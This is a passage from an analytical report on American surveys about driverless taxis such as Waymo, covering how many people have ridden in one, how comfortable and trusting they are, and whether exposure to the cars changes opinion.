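Waymo therefore had roughly one user for every five or six Uber and Lyft users. That is low given how common its cars seem in parts of the city, but most of the county had no service. Kyla Thomas, who directs the survey, told LAist that Waymos were everywhere in Culver City, where Thomas lives. LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* reports that the cars didn't serve the major airports, the San Fernando Valley or the San Gabriel Valley. Someone in the San Fernando Valley could have known about Waymo without being able to hail one from home.

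### Why the estimates differ

Gallup's 10% is double Pew's 5%, a gap too large to be due to chance. With a sample of 1,000, Gallup's figure could easily be off by two or three points, but Pew's is unlikely to be off by more than one. The timing makes the gap harder to explain, because Gallup got its higher figure four months earlier, when fewer people had had the chance to ride.

The type of panel doesn't explain the difference either. Gallup's highest figure came from a random sample, and YouGov's lowest came from volunteers, even though volunteers on online panels may click through questions carelessly and answer yes too often.

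Wording could account for more of the gap. "Ever ride" can sound like a question about habits, so someone who took one Waymo ride on vacation might answer no to Pew and yes to Gallup. The name of the vehicle may matter too, since a passenger in a friend's Tesla might call it "self-driving" or "autonomous" but not "driverless", because the friend was at the wheel. That should have made the Heartbeat figure higher than Gallup's, but it wasn't higher. The Heartbeat survey asked about riding only after people said they had seen such a vehicle, which probably screened out some mistaken answers.

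Another problem affects any survey of something rare. A few people will say yes by mistake, because they misread the question, click the wrong box or have a different vehicle in mind. When almost everyone should be answering no, even a small rate of mistakes adds a lot to the total:

reported share = true share + (share who have not ridden × rate of false yes answers)

Suppose that 30 in every 1,000 adults have ridden in a driverless taxi, and that all 30 say so.

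| Non-riders who wrongly say yes | False yes answers | Total yes answers | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 5% |
| 4% | 39 | 69 | 7% |
| 7% | 68 | 98 | 10% |

The Pew, Heartbeat and Gallup figures could therefore all come from a true share of 3%. In Gallup's case, more than two-thirds of the people who say they have ridden would be wrong. Riders who wrongly say no can't offset these errors, because only 30 in every 1,000 people have ridden. The same mistakes barely affect measured awareness. If 80% of people have heard of the taxis and 2% of the rest falsely say they have, the result rises by only 0.4 points.

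There is some evidence against such high rates of false answers. Only 1.1% of people aged 65 and over in the Heartbeat survey said they had ridden, so at most 1.1% of that age group could have falsely said yes. If 4% of all non-riders answered wrongly, most of them must have been younger.

### More riders than rides

Waymo's ride counts suggest that Gallup's figure, at least, is too high. There are about 267 million adults in the United States, so Gallup's 10% would be 27 million people. Waymo had given a little over 5 million rides by the end of 2024. Even if it had given 400,000 a week from then on, a rate it announced only in February 2026, it would have given fewer than 22 million rides by mid-October 2025.

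Several people can share a ride, but regular customers take dozens of rides each. It is very unlikely that 27 million different adults had ridden in a Waymo by then, and other companies had given far fewer rides. Many of the 10% who told Gallup they had ridden in one must have been thinking of something else or answered by mistake.

Pew's figure of 5% of adults, or about 13 million people, is possible but looks high. Waymo had given roughly 22 million rides by the time of that survey, judging by its weekly figures. If each ride carried an average of one and a half adults, 13 million riders would have taken an average of only about two and a half rides each. If they had averaged five, about 2.5% of adults would have ridden. Nobody outside Waymo knows the real average, but five seems more likely than two and a half because many people in San Francisco use Waymo as they would use Uber.

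The Los Angeles figure looks more realistic. Five percent of the county's adults is a little under 400,000 people. California's filings and Los Angeles' share of the state's cars suggest that Waymo gave roughly 5 million rides there in the year before the survey, or about 13 per user.

Most of the country has no driverless taxis, so it is unlikely to have as many riders per person as Los Angeles County. USC asked only about the past year, while the national surveys asked about any time and place. The shorter period probably matters little, because the cars had been open to everyone in Los Angeles only since November 2024, and one year covers most of that time. The most likely explanation is that USC's question, which named Waymo and appeared in a list of ways to get around, measured use of driverless taxis, while the national questions also picked up other things. The true national share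 of adults who have ridden in a Waymo is probably below 5%.

### Who rides

In the Heartbeat survey, riding varied much more between groups than the overall 7% suggests.

| More likely to have ridden | Share | Less likely to have ridden | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 25–44 | 12.8% | Ages 65 and over | 1.1% |
| Men | 10.2% | Women | 4.1% |
| Graduate degree | 18.1% | Some college or associate degree | 3.1% |
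| Highest household income | 12.6% | Lowest household income | 3.4% |

Batur and Pendyala also found the highest rates in the West, where Waymo has most of its service. The exact percentages may be unreliable. In early 2026 the public could ride in Waymos in only about ten metropolitan areas, so it is hard to believe that 18% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in one.

Other surveys found the same general pattern, which makes it more reliable. James describes Gallup's riders as largely male, college-educated, under 50, better off, and living in cities or suburbs. In Los Angeles, adults under 40 were more likely to have used a driverless service. So were people with a bachelor's degree, even after USC's researchers accounted for household income. White and Black residents used the service more than other groups.

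USC's researchers found that these users closely resembled the people who take Uber and Lyft. YipitData, which collects emailed receipts, found a similar pattern among established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix. The 268 who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 had averaged 18.6 Uber trips in the first half, 72% more than those who never tried Waymo.

The main reason some groups ride more may be that they take more taxis and live where Waymo operates. A retired person who drives everywhere has little reason to hail a Waymo, even if they know a lot about it. Batur and Pendyala think the difference between men and women likely reflects how much each group uses ride-hailing in general.

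### How soon people expect driverless cars to spread

In Gallup's October 2025 poll, 31% of adults expected driverless cars to be in common use in the United States within five years, up from 19% in 2018. Another 34% expected it in six to ten years. In the Heartbeat survey a few months later, just over half of respondents doubted that autonomous vehicles would be widely available in the near future. The two results are compatible, since most of Gallup's respondents didn't expect common use within five years either.

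YouGov asked when driverless cars would become "widespread on U.S. roads," and its respondents expected a much longer wait. Only 5% said the cars were already widespread, 25% chose a date before 2050, 12% said never, and 26% weren't sure.

Nearly two-thirds of Gallup's respondents expected common use by about 2035, while fewer than a third of YouGov's expected widespread use by 2049. Public opinion didn't change that much in the seven months between the polls. "Widespread" probably suggests more cars than "common" does. YouGov also offered "not sure" and dates as late as the 23rd century, which may have made 2060 seem like a moderate answer. Many people probably don't have a firm forecast, so the choices offered strongly affect their answers.

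The doubters in the Gallup and Heartbeat surveys have a good case. Waymo's fleet tripled in the 18 months to November 2026. If it kept tripling at that pace until October 2030, when Gallup's five-year period ends, it would have about 80,000 cars, or one for every 3,600 vehicles now registered in the country. Growth has recently been slower. But their forecast could prove too cautious if Tesla or another carmaker sold millions of cars that could drive without supervision.

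Whether driverless cars will be widely available soon also depends on where a person lives, so the first round of the Heartbeat survey asked respondents when fully self-driving vehicles would be widely available in their area. One possible answer was that they already were.

The public has been too optimistic about how soon driverless vehicles would arrive. In a survey by the robotaxi developer Motional (2021), half of respondents believed driverless vehicles would be available in their communities within five years. Nearly five years later, only 19% of YouGov's respondents said their city or town had driverless taxis.

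Waymo has also been too optimistic about itself. As late as February 2026, Mawakana was predicting more than a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). That target now looks out of reach.

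## Surveys of attitude: comfort, trust and beliefs about safety

Roughly a quarter to a third of American adults are comfortable riding in a driverless car or would want to ride in one. Only 7% think it is currently safer than riding with an average driver. Polls often mix these two questions with a third, about whether people feel at ease walking or driving near the cars, and headline writers then call all the answers "trust".

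### Would people ride?

Batur and Pendyala report that 24.7% of adults in the Heartbeat survey of early 2026 were somewhat or very comfortable with riding alone in an autonomous vehicle. Only 16.1% were comfortable sharing one with strangers, probably because they were uneasy about the strangers rather than the software. People answered on a five-point scale and could choose the middle, so the remaining three-quarters weren't all uncomfortable with riding alone.

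In Pew's February results, 23% of adults said they would be at least somewhat comfortable riding in a driverless car, almost the same share as in the Heartbeat survey. That total includes 7% who said they would be extremely or very comfortable and 16% who said "somewhat". According to Bishop, 71% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable, including 43% who chose "not at all".

More people are willing to ride in a driverless car than are comfortable doing so. In May, 32% told YouGov they would definitely or probably want to ride in one, while 55% would not. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) asked how likely people were to try "a self-driving taxi service such as Waymo", and 56% said not very likely or not likely at all, leaving up to 44% who might. People can be willing to try something once without feeling comfortable with it. The question also mentioned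 Waymo, which led people to think of a taxi rather than a car they might buy.

The most negative headline result comes from AAA, the motoring organization. Its latest annual survey, in 2025, found that 13% of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*), while 61% were afraid and 26% were unsure (My Central Oregon, *AAA*). But 53% said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi (Kelley Blue Book). At least a third of drivers were therefore afraid or unsure but hadn't ruled out a ride, so 13% is a poor estimate of how many people would take one.

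Attitudes vary much more by age and sex than by party. In YouGov's May poll, 47% of adults under 30 were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars, compared with 16% of those 65 and over. The figures were 38% for men and 25% for women. Republicans were slightly more enthusiastic than Democrats, at 35% to 31%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Walking and driving near the cars

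People who never ride in a Waymo may still share the road with one. In the Heartbeat survey, 22.0% were comfortable walking or biking near an autonomous vehicle, and 24.5% were comfortable driving alongside one. YouGov found that in a city with driverless cars, 62% would feel unsafe as pedestrians and 58% would feel unsafe as drivers.

Those numbers need a baseline, and YouGov supplied one by asking about human drivers as well.

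| Would feel somewhat or very unsafe as | With driverless cars | With human drivers only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger | 61% | 12% | 49 points |
| A pedestrian in a city | 62% | 26% | 36 points |
| A driver in a city | 58% | 21% | 37 points |

A quarter of Americans feel unsafe walking in a city with no driverless cars, so the cars do not explain all of the 62%. The difference is largest for passengers, who are used to feeling safe with a human driver.

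About one in five people in the Heartbeat survey agreed that they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. When YouGov asked which was safer to encounter at a crosswalk, only 11% chose the driverless car. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, so the YouGov figure probably reflects people's beliefs better.

### Which beliefs conflict with the crash record?

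This table compares six common answers about safety with the evidence. Gallup's comes from October 2025, and the rest are from YouGov's May poll.

| What people said | Share | How it compares with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A car with an average person driving is safer to ride in than a driverless one | 65% | Conflicts with Waymo's record on city streets |
| A car with an average person driving is safer to meet at a crosswalk | 61% | Conflicts with Waymo's record |
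| A car that I drive is safer to ride in than a driverless one | 72% | Could be true of some people, but probably not all |
| Roads would be safest with all or mostly human-operated cars (Gallup) | 58% | Nobody can test it yet, but Waymo's record points the other way |
| Widespread driverless cars would increase deaths and injuries | 34% | A forecast, which Waymo's record makes less likely |
| Difficulty with unexpected situations is a disadvantage of driverless taxis | 53% | The incident record shows that the difficulty is real |

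The crosswalk answer is the clearest mistake, because by Waymo's own count its cars injure 93% fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. The lack of freeway data hardly affects this comparison, since freeways don't have crosswalks.

The evidence on riding is nearly as strong, at least for city streets. However, YouGov's question didn't mention Waymo, so some people may have been judging other companies' cars. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (MyNewsLA, 2026) is less ambiguous. It reported that most Los Angeles County residents were skeptical of the safety of services "such as Waymo", so vague wording can't explain all of the doubt.

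It is harder to say that people are wrong about their own driving, because nobody has compared Waymo with sober, attentive drivers. In the IIHS study, Waymo crashed about a third as often as the average human driver. If 72% of drivers matched that, the other 28% would have to crash nearly three times as often as average. This is possible, but many of the 72% are probably overrating themselves.

James reports that only 13% of Gallup's respondents thought roads would be safest if every car were driverless, and another 6% chose mostly driverless cars. Gallup's question was about a nationwide fleet that doesn't exist yet, so a person could accept everything in the Waymo studies and still doubt that other companies would do as well.

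Worries about malfunctions and unexpected situations are well founded. But someone who hears mostly about Waymo's failures could easily make the mistake of concluding that its cars injure more people overall than human drivers would.

### Would believing the cars were safe change people's minds?

Beliefs about safety are only loosely connected to willingness to ride. In YouGov's May poll, 32% wanted to ride, but 7% thought a driverless car was safer than an average driver. So more than three-quarters of the would-be riders didn't think a driverless car was safer. They may have been curious, or may have thought the cars were safe enough.

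hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a March 2026 survey of 2,081 people by Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, in which 53% were unwilling to use robotaxis. 42% said they would still refuse if the cars were completely safe. If these were mostly the same people, complete safety would not change the minds of about four in five of those who were unwilling.

That probably understates how much safety matters. People who distrust the cars may find it hard to imagine perfectly safe ones, and answer with the real cars in mind. Still, if even half of those who refuse have reasons other than safety, publishing better crash statistics won't be enough to win over the public.

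### Has opinion improved?

Polls with different wording can't show a trend. Pew found that 7% of respondents were "extremely or very comfortable", and three months later YouGov found that 32% wanted to ride, but the difference isn't evidence that enthusiasm grew that spring.

YouGov asked some of the same questions in September 2025 as in May 2026, in the same words:

| Answer | September 2025 | May 2026 |
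|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars | 25% | 32% |
| Worried about their use | 75% | 69% |
| Would feel safe as a passenger | 25% | 29% |
| Would definitely or probably want to ride | 29% | 32% |
| Support driverless taxis in own city or town | 24% | 31% |
| Oppose them there | 58% | 51% |
| Expect a positive effect on road safety | 19% | 28% |
| Think an average person's car is safer to ride in | 70% | 65% |
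| Think a driverless car is safer to ride in | 7% | 7% |

With samples of about 1,100 respondents, a change of less than roughly five points could easily be due to chance. Support for local driverless taxis clearly rose, as did optimism about road safety. The shares who felt safe and who wanted to ride also rose, but by too little to rule out chance. The share who thought a driverless car was already the safer ride did not change.

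This suggests that people became more hopeful about the technology's future without changing their minds much about today's cars. Answers to another of YouGov's May questions fit that reading. Asked which would be safer to ride in 50 years from now, 34% chose the average person's car and 30% chose the driverless one.

Attitudes worsened after 2022 before they began to recover. In AAA's surveys, the share of respondents who were afraid of self-driving vehicles was 54% in 2021, 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 66% in 2024 (Teslarati, 2024). It fell to 61% in 2025, though the drop from 2024 could be due to chance. The share who would trust riding in one fell from 15% in 2022 to 9% in 2024, then rose to 13% in 2025.

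Gallup also found more doubt about driverless cars in 2025 than in 2018. The share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human-operated cars rose from 47% to 58%, while the share choosing all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% to 19%. With only two readings seven years apart, confidence could have fallen further in between and then partly recovered, as in AAA's figures.

AAA's research foundation repeated a survey of drivers from 2019 to 2025. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with robotaxis fell while comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose, so drivers had not lost faith in automation generally. The most common concern at every level of vehicle automation was that it would malfunction.

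*More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026), published by Scripps in October, reported that Americans may be growing more comfortable with self-driving cars, though many aren't ready to let the car do all the driving. This agrees with YouGov's findings from May. Both came before California barred Waymo from freeways in November, so opinion could have changed since.

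### Jobs, fairness and control

Crash data can't settle some of the most common objections. In YouGov's May poll, 59% named job losses for human drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, and the same share named technical malfunctions. Only 11% expected driverless cars to help the job market, while 43% expected them to hurt it.

People can reasonably disagree about how many jobs will be lost and whether new ones will replace them. A perfect forecast would settle those questions, but people would still have to decide how to weigh drivers' lost income against the injuries prevented.

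Behram Wali, an urban planning researcher at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), argues that many Americans judge automated vehicles by "who benefits and who bears the costs" as well as by whether the technology works (KPBS (2026)). Wali found that willingness to ride was linked to fears about jobs and the income gap. People with more money, education and familiarity with the cars were generally more willing to ride, but they often shared those fears. Wali concludes that awareness campaigns can help but won't be enough on their own.

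Three in four respondents in the Heartbeat survey thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. In California, state agencies decide where Waymo may carry passengers, so a city council that objects has limited power. A resident who thinks this is wrong has a complaint about democracy, which even a much lower crash rate would not resolve.

The same proportion wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. Waymo doesn't let its passengers drive. Letting them take over could make rides more dangerous, because some taxi passengers are drunk or have never learned to drive. But it is sensible to want a way out of a car that has stopped on a railroad crossing, for example.

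In YouGov's poll, 40% listed confusion about liability after accidents as a disadvantage, and 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars, including 49% who wanted much more. *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) reported in June that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. People can support the technology and still want strict rules for it, as they do with air travel.

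### A 2026 headline with answers from 2021

Coverage of Wali's study also shows how easily readers can mistake old answers for current opinion. HealthDay (2026) reported in March that more than 60% of Americans "say they wouldn't ride in a driverless car". The article listed ten cities where Waymo was carrying passengers, then explained that the 4,631 adults in the study had answered Pew's questions in late 2021.

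At that time, Waymo's driverless service was open to the public only in the Phoenix area, so nearly everyone in the survey was judging a service they had no chance to try. A reader who saw only the summary would assume that respondents knew about a service in ten cities and had rejected it.

The mistake could also create a false trend. The 60% reported in the news in March and the 55% in YouGov's May poll came from differently worded questions asked more than four years apart. If someone compared them, opposition would seem to have fallen by at least five points in two months.

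The study's other figures may also have changed a great deal since 2021. At that time, 85% of respondents expected widespread automated vehicles to put ride-hailing and delivery workers out of work. About 46% thought the technology would widen the income gap, and only 6% thought it would narrow it. The link Wali found between economic fears and unwillingness to ride is more likely to have lasted, because it doesn't depend on how many people hold each view, but it would take a new survey to confirm that.

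### How Americans compare with people elsewhere

Americans are somewhat more wary of driverless cars than people in most other countries, but far from the most wary. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed 2024 surveys from 29 countries and found that 57% of adults were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Concern was above average in the United States and highest in the Philippines, while people in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable.

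Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in the attitudes that Bautista and colleagues studied, which also included views on robotic surgery and AI taking jobs. Attitudes vary far more among Americans than between the average American and the average Korean.

YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. An earlier YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, from October 2025, found that 79% had little or no trust in driverless taxis and that 85% would choose a taxi with a human driver if price and convenience were the same. Neither poll's results are directly comparable with Pew's 71% for the United States, because the questions were different.

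The concerns Britons give about self-driving cars depend on how pollsters ask. Jervis (2026) reported in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that Britons feared job losses most. But in June polling on the London Datastore, a public data site, only 25% of Londoners named job losses as a concern about using autonomous vehicles. More worried about unexpected situations (48%), collisions and other road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%). A question about using a vehicle makes people think about what could happen to them as passengers, so job losses may rank higher when they think about society as a whole.

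Like Americans, Londoners seem more doubtful about today's self-driving cars than about future ones. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most felt uncomfortable with the cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

### Why Waymo's image fell while interest rose

YouGov found in 2026 that impressions of Waymo had worsened while willingness to use it had grown. Both can happen at once because the two scores measure different things. Brand trackers usually score impression as the share of people who feel positive about a company minus the share who feel negative, while consideration counts only the people who would use it.

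Suppose that in January, 20 out of 100 people like Waymo, 10 dislike it and 12 would consider riding. By October, 25 like it, 20 dislike it and 16 would consider riding. Waymo's impression score, the share who like it minus the share who dislike it, has fallen from 10 to 5, even though more people like it and more would consider riding. A company can gain both admirers and critics as it becomes better known.

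Waymo's expansion probably contributed too. Someone in Nashville had little reason to consider using Waymo until its cars arrived this year, but people anywhere in the country could read about Waymos blocking an ambulance or driving past a school bus and think less of the company.

Someone can also dislike Waymo and still use it for a quiet ride home at 2 a.m. When YouGov asked in May about the advantages of a driverless taxi over one with a human driver, 45% chose not having to tip, 40% chose availability at all hours, 34% chose not having to talk to anyone, and only 17% chose fewer accidents.

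## Comparisons by exposure: whether seeing or riding in the cars changes minds

People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more comfortable with them than people who haven't. In the Heartbeat survey of early 2026, nearly 72% of those who had ridden in one said they would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of those who had not. Batur and Pendyala call experience the strongest predictor of comfort in their data, ahead of age, education and income.

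Riding may affect people's views, but most of this gap could exist even if rides changed almost no one's mind. Studies that survey people both before and after a ride find smaller and less consistent effects.

Riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transportation and to say they would cross the street in front of a self-driving car. But they were no less likely to want manual control in an emergency, or to want communities to have a say in how AI is used.

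Careless respondents who click "yes" to everything may explain a little of the gap, but probably not much, because they would also have made riders look keener on manual control and oversight.

JD Power found a similar gap in August 2024, when 76% of riders were confident in the technology, compared with 34% of people who had only seen robotaxis in their own city and 20% of a national sample. But riders don't necessarily think the cars drive better than people do. In July 2023, JD Power surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco who had ridden in a robotaxi or seen one. Nearly 60% of riders and non-riders alike said robotaxis drove no better than humans, according to Autobody News' *Most People Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community*. CBT News' *New J.D. Power study reveals most consumers still uneasy about robotaxis* reported that only 51% of riders kept a high level of trust during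 the ride.

### Cities with Waymo and cities without it

People who live where Waymo operates also have warmer views. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report surveyed more than 3,000 consumers, and Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis, But Only When They Show Up*, gave the results in January 2026:

| Answer | In Waymo's service areas | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis should be legal | 52% | 34% |
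| Parents who would let their children ride | 30% | 12% |
| Women more concerned about the technology's safety than about harassment or assault by human drivers | 56% | 69% |

Kothari doesn't say how many respondents lived in the six metropolitan areas that Waymo then served. If the sample matched the population, roughly 350 did, enough to rule out chance as the explanation for an 18-point gap on legality. But the survey took place only once, so it can't show that anyone was "warming up", and people in those cities may have liked the idea all along.

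Waymos are common in Los Angeles, but only 9% of the county's residents told USC's researchers this spring that autonomous vehicles were safe from accidents. That was the lowest share for any form of transportation, below Uber and Lyft (12%), the bus (19%), the Metro (23%) and private vehicles (27%).

Those answers reflect less badly on Waymo than they seem to. Los Angeles residents gave low ratings to everything they rated, and the difference between Waymo and human-driven Ubers was small enough to be due to chance. Waymo also didn't serve most of Los Angeles County.

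Angelenos were more positive about safety from harassment or crime. On that measure, 23% rated autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Women accounted for nearly all of that difference, with 21% rating driverless services safe and 13% rating human-driven ones safe. Women who take a Waymo late at night to avoid a strange driver may not care much whether it drives more safely than a person would.

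### How self-selection could produce the gap

People choose whether to ride in a Waymo, and those who already like the idea are more likely to ride than those who dislike it. Riders would therefore be more comfortable with the cars than non-riders even if the rides had no effect.

Suppose that 243 of 1,000 adults are comfortable with riding alone before any of them has tried it. About one in five of them, or 48 people, then takes a ride. Only about one in 34 of the other 757 does, or 22 people, perhaps because a friend booked the car. Even if nobody changes their mind, a pollster would find that 48 of the 70 riders (69%) are comfortable, compared with 195 of the 930 non-riders (21%).

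Self-selection alone has produced 48 of the 51 percentage points in the Heartbeat gap. If the ride makes two of the 22 reluctant riders comfortable, the share of comfortable riders rises to 71%, almost exactly what the survey found.

The example assumes that comfortable people are seven times as likely to ride. That isn't far-fetched, since the share who had ridden varied about as widely between education and age groups. But nobody has measured the true ratio, and the answer depends heavily on it:

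| How likely comfortable people are to ride, compared with others | Riders who were already comfortable | Reluctant riders | Reluctant riders who must have changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 15 | 55 | 35 |
| Four times as likely | 38 | 32 | 12 |
| Seven times as likely | 48 | 22 | 2 |

A pollster would get the same 71% and 21% in all three rows. Riding changes the minds of nearly two-thirds of the reluctant riders in the first row, but fewer than one in ten in the last.

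Some people ride for reasons that have little to do with how comfortable they are with driverless cars. In Wuhan, China, Baidu's driverless taxis cost about a third as much as ordinary ones. *From Trial to Deployment* (Cai and Wang, 2026) surveyed 336 people there and found that sensitivity to cost was one of the two strongest predictors of choosing a robotaxi. If low fares attract people who would rather have a human driver, comparing riders with non-riders gives a better measure of the effect of the ride itself.

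Comparing cities has a similar problem, because Waymo chooses where to operate. It started in large cities with mild winters, plenty of taxi customers and state governments that allowed driverless taxis. People there may have been friendlier to the technology before the cars arrived. It would be fairer to compare Waymo's cities with similar cities it hasn't reached yet than with the rest of the country.

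### The same people before and after a ride

Surveying the same people before and after they ride can at least show whether anyone changed their mind. Stopher, Magassy and colleagues did this in the Phoenix suburbs between September 2019 and mid-2020 for *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand* (2021). Older and disabled people who already used a subsidized taxi program could take a Waymo instead for a flat $3. Fifty-one volunteers answered a survey beforehand, 35 answered another around the time the service ended, and 39 answered a final one two months later. Thirty of the volunteers took 1,131 Waymo rides, always with a safety operator aboard.

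The rides didn't make people more willing to ride without an operator. Between 70% and 80% of the volunteers were willing in all three surveys, including the one before the rides began, so there was little room for an increase.

Before the service began, 47% of the people who went on to use Waymo agreed that self-driving cars were safer than human-driven ones, and 64% agreed in the second survey. Stopher and colleagues found the increase statistically significant, but those percentages work out to 14 of 30 people and then 18 of 28. The researchers had also hoped to recruit 25 people as a comparison group. The published percentages suggest they ended up with about seven, which was too few to tell how far opinions would have shifted without any rides.

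The volunteers seem to have enjoyed the service. Among Waymo users, 70% strongly agreed that they felt safe in its cars, while 29% said the same of the program's ordinary taxis. Yet the share of all respondents who expected to use self-driving vehicles for none of their trips rose from zero beforehand to 10% in the last survey, which is only about four people. Stopher and colleagues suspect that the small service area and awkward pick-up points put them off.

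An uncomfortable ride can make people think less of driverless vehicles. Long, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians*, surveyed 161 people before and after they rode a driverless shuttle in Dunedin, Florida. The shuttle followed a mile-long loop at no more than about 12 miles per hour, with an attendant aboard, while a research assistant counted the abrupt stops. More abrupt stops left riders with worse attitudes, especially about driving near the shuttle.

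This is better evidence of cause than the gap between riders and non-riders, because passengers couldn't choose how often the shuttle braked hard. But a slow shuttle is very different from a Waymo. In Phoenix, all but one of the people who had used Waymo called the ride smooth and comfortable.

Other studies report larger gains. In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal*, older adults' trust rose from 7.1 to 9.2 out of 10 over a set of autonomous journeys. Trust was about as high after an unexpected stop as after an expected one. Cai and Wang describe a field test in South Korea in which good experiences raised trust and made people more inclined to use driverless taxis. But Long and colleagues note that in earlier ride studies, a sizable minority often came away with a worse opinion.

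All of these studies depend on people who agreed to ride, so they can't show how a ride would affect the Americans most uncomfortable with driverless cars, many of whom would refuse to get in.

Waymo could help answer part of the question by inviting people from its waiting lists at random. Researchers could then compare those invited with those still waiting. Both groups would have wanted to ride, so any difference in their views after a few months would probably come from the service.

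### San Francisco in 2023 and 2025

The largest change in one city was in San Francisco. In September 2023, 44% of voters supported allowing driverless vehicles to carry passengers on the city's roads, and 51% opposed it. By July 2025, 67% supported it and 29% opposed it, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). Strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%. The second poll included 802 voters, so a shift this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

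It also seems too large to be just part of a national trend. In AAA's surveys, the share of US drivers afraid of self-driving vehicles fell by only seven points between 2023 and 2025, so something probably changed in San Francisco in particular.

Familiarity is one possible explanation for the change in opinion, and it is the one favored by GrowSF, an advocacy group that likes the cars. In *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), the group blames some of the earlier doubt on "anti-technology activists". But a professional polling firm ran the 2025 survey, and the question was neutral. When supporters explained their view in their own words, 30% said the cars were safer than human driving, and another 16% said they were safer than ride-shares.

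Voters in the first poll had already been living with Waymo's cars, though, so the two polls don't compare San Francisco before and after the company arrived. Waymo began giving public rides there in late 2022. The company dates its commercial launch to 2023, according to the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie welcomes autonomous vehicles to Market Street*.

GrowSF says incidents involving Cruise's cars had also fed public doubts, so support in the 2023 poll may have been unusually low. Cruise's worst crash came in October 2023, just after that poll, and opinion may have fallen further before it recovered. By July 2025 Cruise was gone, so a question about driverless taxis in San Francisco was in practice a question about Waymo. Some of the 23-point rise in support may have come from voters liking Waymo better than Cruise, rather than from their getting used to driverless cars.

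Even in San Francisco, many people have reservations about self-driving cars. In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 voters, 42% considered the cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. This is consistent with the 67%, since a person can have mixed feelings about the cars and still want them to be legal.

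A stronger study would track opinion in a new Waymo city and in a similar city without the service, starting before the launch. The two rounds of the Heartbeat survey might allow a rough version of this comparison. Waymo began service in Austin, Atlanta and Miami between the two rounds, and if respondents were spread evenly across the population, the second round included nearly 400 people from those areas. If both rounds asked about comfort in the same words, researchers could check whether comfort rose faster in those areas than elsewhere.

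### Sharing the street with the cars

Most people who encounter a Waymo will never ride in it. They will cross in front of it, cycle beside it or get stuck behind it, and they don't benefit from a passenger's pleasant ride.

The best-known evidence comes from Pittsburgh, from the years when Uber, Argo AI and others tested self-driving cars there with people behind the wheel. Bike Pittsburgh, a cycling and walking group, collected 1,119 responses for a survey it published in 2017 and 795 for a second one two years later. Between the surveys, the share of respondents who had encountered a self-driving car rose from 35% to 53% while cycling and from 46% to 61% while walking. Bike Pittsburgh's *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) found a slight shift toward feeling safer around the cars. In both surveys, respondents felt safer sharing the road with self-driving cars than with human drivers.

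Many respondents in the second survey called their encounters "unremarkable". Some in the first had found the cars' cautious driving unpredictable. People may have got used to it, or the cars may have improved, but the second survey didn't follow the people who answered the first. Bike Pittsburgh found respondents through its website, its email list and news articles, and nearly half said they were members. People who cycle in traffic may have an especially low opinion of human drivers.

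Self-selection is a smaller problem when studying people who have seen the cars than when studying riders, because pedestrians have little control over which cars drive past. Using Bike Pittsburgh's data, Penmetsa and colleagues found in *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles* (2019) that people who had encountered the cars expected more safety benefits from them. However, enthusiasts may be better at spotting a self-driving car. Long and colleagues also note that another analysis of the Pittsburgh surveys found no substantial improvement in attitudes.

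People who were more familiar with the technology also rated it safer. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) gives an average safety rating of about 4.0 out of 5 among people who were extremely familiar with the technology and 2.8 among those who weren't familiar with it at all. Bedekar dates the data to 2021, but the number of responses fits Bike Pittsburgh's 2019 survey. Self-selection is a problem here too, because people who like self-driving cars are more likely to read about them.

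In the Florida shuttle study, participants' views turned negative after the ride more often when they answered as pedestrians or drivers than when they answered as passengers. They had only been inside the shuttle, so they had to imagine encountering one on foot or in a car.

### Good statistics and bad news

Experience isn't the only thing that might change minds. People might also respond to crash statistics or to reports of accidents.

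Bike Pittsburgh ran its second survey after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, and asked how her death had affected people's views on sharing the road with self-driving cars. About 60% reported no change, 37% said their opinion had worsened, and nearly 3% said it had improved. In written comments, many respondents blamed Uber and its handling of the crash rather than the technology.

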